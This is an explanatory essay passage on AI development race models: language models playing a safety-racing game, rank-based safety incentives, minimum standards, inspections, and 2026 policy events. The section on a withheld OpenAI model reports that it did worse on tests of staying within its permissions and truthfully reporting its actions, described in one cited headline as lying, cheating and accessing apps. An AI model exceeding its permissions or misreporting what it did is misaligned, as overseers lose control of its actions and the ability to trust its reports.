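In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model mostly repeated a few patterns of play, while people's play varied widely.

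Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, which allow a comparison by rank.

| Model and instructions | Leader plays Unsafe | Middle | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, told to be risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without personality instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but when instructed to seek risk, it took more when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurs because Unsafe moves are faster, so players that often choose them tend to take the lead. A study of real developers would face the same problem, because if the leader spent the least on safety, its low spending might be why it was ahead.

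It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. In a separate test, a small model from Alibaba recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17%. These races provide little evidence of how companies behave, but they may become more relevant if developers let AI agents decide how much testing to do.

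### Ranking safety itself

If customers or regulators rewarded developers for ranking high on safety, each developer would have a reason not to fall behind its rivals, but the ranking wouldn't stop all of them from becoming less safe together. A developer that cut safety alone would drop in the ranking. But if three developers with safety levels of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 all cut them by 0.3, each would keep its place.

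Whether to reward the safest developer or penalise the least safe depends on whose failures matter. In Gan's model, a disaster can start at any company, so the least safe one deserves the most attention. A penalty for last place should suit this case, because Giebe and Gürtler found that weaker contestants work harder to avoid being last. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters, so a safety prize would do little good if it went to a cautious developer that was trailing.

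The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives leading developers letter grades. Each grade depends on the developer's own record, but readers can easily turn the grades into a ranking. If grades improve in a later edition, the cause could be the index or new laws that require developers to publish safety plans. A better test of the index's effect would be whether developers improved more on the graded practices than on similar ungraded ones. Even if they did, they might only have published better documents, which costs less than making a model safer.

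A minimum standard doesn't depend on rank, but its effect on a race depends on which ranks it covers. For example, teams A and B again have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.7 and an enmity of 1, but there is now a legal minimum safety level of 0.4.

| Who must meet the minimum | A's safety | B's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 0 | A | 70% |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.4 | A | 30% |
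| Only the follower, B | 0.7 | 0.4 | A | 30% |
| Only the leader, A | 0.4 | Just under 0.1 | B | Just over 90% |

The minimum works by limiting how far the follower can cut safety. Once B can't drop below 0.4, A can raise its own safety level to 0.7 without falling behind. If the law covers only A, it lowers A's score to 1.6, and B wins with almost no precautions. B can overtake A this way only when it is close behind. If A's lead were 0.8, A would choose a safety level of 0.8 anyway, and the minimum would not slow it down.

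Gan's model suggests that a minimum for safety spending has a limited effect when companies are racing, even if it covers all of them. When every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing companies raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% with the same safety spending under a common rule on speed.

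Penalties also depend on a good chance of catching offenders. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that nobody uses an unsafe team's products if the team is caught. Suppose three teams share a market worth 4 per round, safety costs 1 and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast. If the other two teams are safe, a team earns more in that round by cutting safety unless the chance of being caught is above 81%. If the other two are unsafe, safety is worthwhile when that chance is above 31%, because the one safe team takes the whole market when they are caught. Rare inspections may therefore be enough to keep some teams safe, but not all of them.

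### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes these as tests of whether the model stays within its permissions and whether it reports its actions truthfully.

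The simple race model would not predict OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level that month, and the model predicts that teams cut safety most when they are level. But the decision may not have hurt OpenAI much. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

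Customers also have reasons to avoid a model that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did. In this case, safety may have been part of the product's quality, so more of it would not have lowered OpenAI's score. A harder test of the race models would be a case in which a developer gave up a lead to prevent a harm its customers would not notice.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision and for earlier pauses in development, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. In the race models, a company's willingness to hold back can depend on how close its rivals are, which supports that worry. Withholding a release also doesn't necessarily slow research, because a developer can keep using an unreleased model internally.

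### The White House accord and state law

In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Such calls may serve the firms' own interests. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

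The agreement that followed does not limit speed. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still make companies safer at a given speed, but the model doesn't measure how well audits work.

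The accord also leaves out close followers such as Moonshot and Alibaba. If it slowed the signatories a lot, the lead could shift towards companies outside it, as in the case where only team A has to meet the minimum.

California's law leaves out followers in a different way, by applying its extra duties only to developers above a revenue threshold. Z.ai was far below that threshold in 2025, yet it had one of the strongest open models by June 2026. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a developer puts on the leader. For now, the exemption probably makes little difference to the race. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but lets them decide how much safety is enough, so complying shouldn't slow them much. If the state later set a demanding minimum and kept the revenue threshold, a capable developer with low revenue could gain an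 advantage by being less careful.
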